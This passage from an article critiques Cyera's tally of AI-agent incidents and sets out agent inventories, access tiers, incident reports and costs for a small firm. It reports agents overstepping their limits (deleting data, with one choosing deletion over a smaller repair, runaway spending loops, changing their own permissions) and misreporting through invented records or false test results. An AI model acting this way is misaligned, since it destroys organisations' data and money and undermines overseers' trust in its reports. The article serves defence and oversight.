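Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* reports 188 cases in which AI systems harmed organisations without any outside attacker. Halamish and Tokarev began with 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, taken from incident databases, research, news and online discussions. They used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, select the relevant ones and group them, and people then reviewed the results. This left 344 cases that Cyera calls verified, including the 188 without an outside attacker.

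The method is reasonable for a first search, but Cyera doesn't publish the rules for including a case or say how often the reviewers corrected the model. "Verified" may mean only that someone found the report and thought it fitted. A model has already processed some of the source material. For example, the OECD monitor's entry *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026) has an AI-generated summary.

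Cyera's published numbers are also inconsistent. It sorts its incidents into 59 cases of poor access control, 22 of exposed data and 137 of real-world damage, a total of 218. Some cases may belong to two categories, or the categories may include incidents with attackers, but Cyera doesn't explain the discrepancy. Later in the same text, it reports 18 cases of exposed data instead of 22.

Several of Cyera's examples fit poorly in a count of damage to companies by agents. One is a user's complaint that Claude Code moved about 1,446 units of a digital currency between two of his own accounts. Another is a Sears chatbot whose records were publicly accessible, which sounds like the result of a badly configured database rather than something the chatbot did. Cyera also includes robotaxis that stopped and stranded their passengers.

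Well-documented cases show that Cyera did little to check some entries. It says that PocketOS permanently lost some data, although Crane had announced the data's recovery a month before Cyera published. It describes the two Amazon outages without mentioning Amazon's denial. It also lists three "separate" runaway agents that each cost exactly $47,000. These could be separate incidents, but it seems at least as likely that they are three versions of one story.

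*The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (Cyera, 2026) uses the same kind of incident to introduce Agent Guardian, a product that Cyera launched that summer and has an interest in selling. Halamish and Tokarev argue that the true total is higher than 188 because companies conceal such incidents. They may be right, but duplicates and doubtful entries would make the true total lower, so 188 is neither a minimum nor an estimate of it.

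The collection is still useful as a list of things that can go wrong. Deletion is the largest group of real-world damage, with 65 of the 137 cases, which supports putting backups and deletion limits first. Another 23 involve damage that nobody notices immediately, such as invented records or false test results. Cyera found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December. More agents were running by then and more people were reporting agents' mistakes, so the rise doesn't show that each agent became more dangerous.

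### An inventory with owners and expiry dates

A company can start its inventory with credentials, because an agent needs one to change anything on a platform. Ana's company would list its tokens, service accounts and connected OAuth applications, then ask who uses each of them. It would find more agents by checking bills from AI companies and lists of scheduled jobs. Agents that work through an employee's own login are the hardest to find, so the company also has to ask people. It will get better answers if it promises not to punish anyone who reports an agent by a certain date.

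Each entry can be short:

```
agent        deployment-summary
owner        ana (deputy: marta)
purpose      Summarise failed staging deployments each morning
access       staging-logs:read; post to one chat channel
credential   grant 61, expires 2027-02-01
spend limit  $5 a day
last review  2026-11-03
to stop it   revoke grant 61, then delete the scheduled job
```

The owner should be a person rather than a team, because each member of a team can assume that somebody else is watching. The deputy takes over during holidays. When an owner leaves, the company should transfer or stop each of their agents before closing their login, and replace any credential they could have copied.

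Expiry dates on credentials cut off agents that this process misses. If a credential lasts 90 days, a forgotten agent loses its access within that time. The risk is that a useful agent will stop because its owner ignored an email. The company can reduce that risk by warning both the owner and the deputy two weeks ahead, and by suspending the agent for a while before deleting anything. If customers depend on the agent, a failed renewal should alert the engineer on duty.

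An inventory of agents goes out of date if updating it is voluntary. The company should therefore issue agent credentials only to registered agents, and set each credential's expiry date from the register. An unregistered agent could still use a person's login, but people would have less reason to allow this if registering an agent took five minutes.

### Tiers of access and incident reports

Approval that takes three weeks for every agent will drive people to avoid it, as the salesperson did. The checks should depend on what an agent can damage:

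| Tier | Example | Before the agent starts | While it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Drafts text from its user's own notes | The user adds it to the inventory | The credential expires after 90 days |
| Team | Reads customer records or restarts staging services | The team's manager approves its purpose and access | The owner reviews it every quarter |
| Production | Changes live settings or prices | A second person compares its role with its task | A second person approves changes that are hard to reverse |
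| Excluded | Deletes backups or changes its own permissions | Nobody can approve this access | The platform refuses the request |

Many companies already work roughly this way. In Token Security's survey, 53% let agents handle low-risk tasks alone and had people review riskier actions. But an agent can change tier without anyone deciding that it should. The salesperson's agent would need a new approval to send quotes instead of drafting them, so the access it receives for drafting should not let it send.

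People should report an incident whenever an agent does something outside its purpose, even if nothing breaks. A near miss can reveal a faulty role before it causes an outage. Amazon says it reviews operational incidents regardless of their effect on customers, a practice worth copying. The report should state what the agent did, which credential it used, what it had read beforehand and which check should have stopped it. It should also name one change, the person who will make it and the date.

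Such a report needs to give a more specific cause than "user error". For the Kiro incident, the investigators would need to explain why the role was too broad, why no second person had to approve the change and why the agent chose deletion over a smaller repair. They could then test the fix by giving an agent the same fault in a copy of the environment.

### What this costs a small firm

Consider a hypothetical firm with 12 employees and 15 agents, where an hour of staff time costs $80. The first year might require:

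| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Find the agents and record them | 16 |
| Review each agent for 15 minutes every quarter | 15 |
| Check bills and spending limits for half an hour each month | 6 |
| Spend three hours each quarter restoring a backup | 12 |
| Write four incident reports at two hours each | 8 |
| Total | 57 |

That comes to $4,560. Separate backup storage at $30 a month adds $360, for a total of $4,920. The next year's cost falls to about $3,640 because the firm has already built the inventory. The retry loop in Cyera's collection cost $4,200 in three hours. The firm may not prevent a loss like that every year, but the price is modest for a business that depends on its data.

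A spreadsheet is enough to keep track of 15 agents. Automated discovery, which the surveys' sponsors sell, makes more sense for an organisation with thousands of agents and no practical way to ask everyone what they are running. If the small firm can spare only one day, it should put a backup where no agent can reach it, set hard spending limits, revoke tokens that nobody recognises, and list the agents that remain.

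Amazon's peer review is harder for a small firm to copy. A firm with one engineer has nobody else who can judge an infrastructure change, and approval from a colleague who doesn't understand the change adds little protection. The firm can instead keep agents out of production, delay deletions by at least a day, and pay an outside engineer for an hour or two to review a risky migration beforehand.
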